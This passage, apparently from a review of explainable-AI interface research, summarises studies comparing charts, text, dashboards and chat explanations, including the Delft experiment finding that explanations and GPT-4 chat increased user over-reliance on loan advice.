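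In a separate interview, one user said that typing an observation had made him think critically about the data. Some of the benefit could therefore come from writing the claim down, which may act as cognitive forcing, rather than from the new chart. All three interviewees thought that users would first need some knowledge of charts and AI explanations, which limits the tool's value for beginners.

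### Text or graphics?

People's preferences are a poor guide to which form they understand best. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, found strong differences between experts and lay users. Lay users preferred visual explanations but did significantly worse with them. They understood a chart combined with text better than a chart alone, and the combination was no harder to use.

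A larger online experiment suggests that whether a graphic or a bulleted list works better depends on the kind of explanation. Its 280 participants, all with at least a high school education, used a model's help to judge either people's risk of obesity or defendants' risk of reoffending. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, in one of the two forms, or no explanation. Each group had 20 people.

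The first kind was feature attribution and the second was a counterfactual, both of which appeared in the loan example. The third was a rule. For the applicant the bank refused, a rule might be: "If income is below $45,000, debt is above $10,000 and time in the job is under three years, refuse the loan."

Participants then picked the columns they thought the model had used. In the obesity task, people who read attributions or rules as text picked more of the columns named in the explanation than people who saw graphics did. Counterfactuals worked better as graphics. In the reoffending task, the format made no significant difference.

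Rules also led to the fewest wrong picks in the obesity task. For the typical participant, the rule named about 90% of the columns they chose. The figure for counterfactuals was about 30%, no better than with no explanation. This comparison is unfair to counterfactuals because they name only what would have to change, so someone who picked another column could have been right about the model and still lost points.

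The experiment mostly measured whether people could read an explanation, and many failed even this modest test. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their scores. In the obesity task, graphics made people more confident when the model had disagreed with their first answer, and a designer could easily mistake that confidence for understanding.

The results favor adding a sentence or two beside an importance chart rather than replacing the chart. Specialists in other fields may want this too. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations adapted for clinicians higher for trust and usability than raw SHAP charts, though these ratings are opinions rather than test results.

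### Dashboard against chat: the Delft experiment

Dashboard users have to know which chart answers their question, while chat users can just ask it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two interfaces.

Participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each one, they first gave their own answer, then saw the model's advice and could change their mind. The model was right in seven of the ten cases. More than three-quarters of the participants had no background in machine learning.

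One group saw only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five explanations, including SHAP, a counterfactual and what-if controls. A third group got the same explanations through a chat in which they chose questions with buttons. A fourth group used a similar chat that also steered them toward the inputs they had given as reasons for their first answer. These four groups had 245 members. The researchers later added 61 people who could type any question into a chat run on GPT-4, a 2023 model, which wrote up the explanations in fluent text.

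| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Chat using people's reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The last row shows how often people kept a correct first answer when the model contradicted it. Without explanations, they did so more than half the time. With a dashboard or a button chat, they did so about a quarter of the time, and with GPT-4 about one time in nine. All four groups with explanations did significantly worse than the group without, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group.

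Accuracy didn't fall, because people with explanations also accepted more good advice, though only the group with the ordinary button chat accepted significantly more than the advice-only group. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, and every group averaged below the 70% that people would have scored by always following the model. The explanations took extra time but didn't make people noticeably better at telling good advice from bad.

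Everyone in the experiment committed to an answer before seeing the model's, as in one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. This didn't prevent over-reliance. It may have reduced it, but the experiment couldn't test that because no group saw the model's answer first. Steering the chat toward people's own reasons made no significant difference.

The model was wrong only three times, so each person had at most three chances to resist bad advice, and the averages depend on few decisions. The researchers added the GPT-4 group later, outside their registered plan, so its members could have differed from the others. The experiment also can't show whether a current chatbot would be better at pointing out doubtful advice.

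He and colleagues state in their summary that chat can lead to better understanding and more trust than a dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference in either between the dashboard and the button chats. Aishwarya's *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (2023), the master's thesis behind the experiment, plainly reports the lack of a difference.

The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower on a measure of how well people understood which inputs mattered. It compared the three inputs people gave as reasons for their own decision with SHAP's ranking. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly, so the result is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems.

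### The illusion of explanatory depth

People believe they understand something in more detail than they do, and they discover the gap only when they have to explain it themselves. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

Explanations of AI can create the same illusion of understanding. Chromik reports two studies in which people rated their understanding of a model lower after they had tried to describe it and predict its output. Users who only read explanations don't test their understanding this way. They feel that they understand the model because each chart or answer makes sense to them.

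He and colleagues suggest that this illusion caused the over-reliance in their experiment, and that fluent answers from a language model strengthened it. As evidence, they report that people over-relied on the system more when they thought they understood it better, found the explanations more useful or trusted it more. The illusion is a plausible cause, but they did not test for it directly, which would have required asking people to explain the model and then rate their understanding again.

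At least two other causes could produce the same pattern. People who trusted automation more from the start also gave higher ratings for understanding. The content of the explanations may also matter. SHAP scores and decision paths show how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right, so a user who reads several of them mostly sees reasons to agree.

### The Explainability Assistant in energy and healthcare

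Some chat tools do not let a language model write the explanation. In the Explainability Assistant, an open-source tool, the language model turns a question into a command, such as "predict for patient 42", and ordinary software runs it. In the healthcare version, the software displays the results in fixed templates, and the language model never receives them. This protects patients' data and prevents the language model from misreporting a result.

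The language model can still choose the wrong command. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 requests. The one they used with participants, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, chose the right commands and details for 87% of all requests but for only 2 of the 15 that conflicted with the earlier conversation. When a request didn't name a patient, some of the other models silently picked patient 0 or 1. The screen lists each command, so an attentive user could notice a mistake, but someone with no technical training may not look.

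*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version with three energy specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience and at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning. The specialists answered five questions about predictions of a building's energy use with a dashboard, then five with the chat. They got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the chat, and all three gave the chat the top rating for wanting to use it again.

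With 15 answers per tool, the gap between 93% and 100% is a single answer. All three specialists used the dashboard first, so they had already practiced on similar questions when they reached the chat. Three people are too few to show what other specialists would prefer, and these three were not beginners in machine learning.

The healthcare study varied the order. Both tools gave the same explanations of a model that predicts heart disease. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five because their answers suggested they had used AI or were taking part only for the payment. The remaining five were mostly students and trainees, and none was a machine-learning specialist.

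For one question, participants had to name the input that had contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five named the input that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and two participants said they weren't sure which one to use. The chat avoided this problem because its answer covered only the patient in question.

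However, the chat confused one participant about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe that model, the participant named Gemini, the language model running the chat. This confusion meant they could not sensibly judge how reliable the predictions were.

Participants typically rated the chat two points higher (out of five) than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but not for trust or future use. All three interviewees wanted a tool that combined the two. One thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic.

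Neither study settles whether chat is better than a dashboard. They had eight participants in total, which is far too few, and the researchers in the healthcare study had to discard half of the responses. More importantly, both studies asked people to look things up. Krjutškov and colleagues say they designed their study to emphasize appropriate reliance, but neither study asked people to decide whether to accept a prediction, so neither could detect the over-reliance found at Delft. Fixed templates might avoid the persuasive effect of GPT-4's fluent answers, which would be a good reason to prefer them, but nobody has tested this.

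### Which addition suits which task?

A chat seems a good choice for looking up a fact about one case, provided it shows which case and which model it is describing. A dashboard could probably offer much of the same benefit by labeling its charts "this patient" and "all patients". Charts remain useful for getting an overview or comparing cases, and some participants in both Explainability Assistant studies valued them for this.

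A short text next to the chart is a sensible default when readers need to pick out the reasons for a prediction. Writing their own interpretation as a claim that the data could contradict should help readers check it, although the evidence for this is preliminary.

Decisions about whether to follow a model need more care. Of the additions covered here, delaying the model's answer has the best evidence, but people in the meal experiment who got the delayed answer still accepted nearly half of the AI's errors. On present evidence, adding a fluent chatbot to such decisions is risky, even if users like it.
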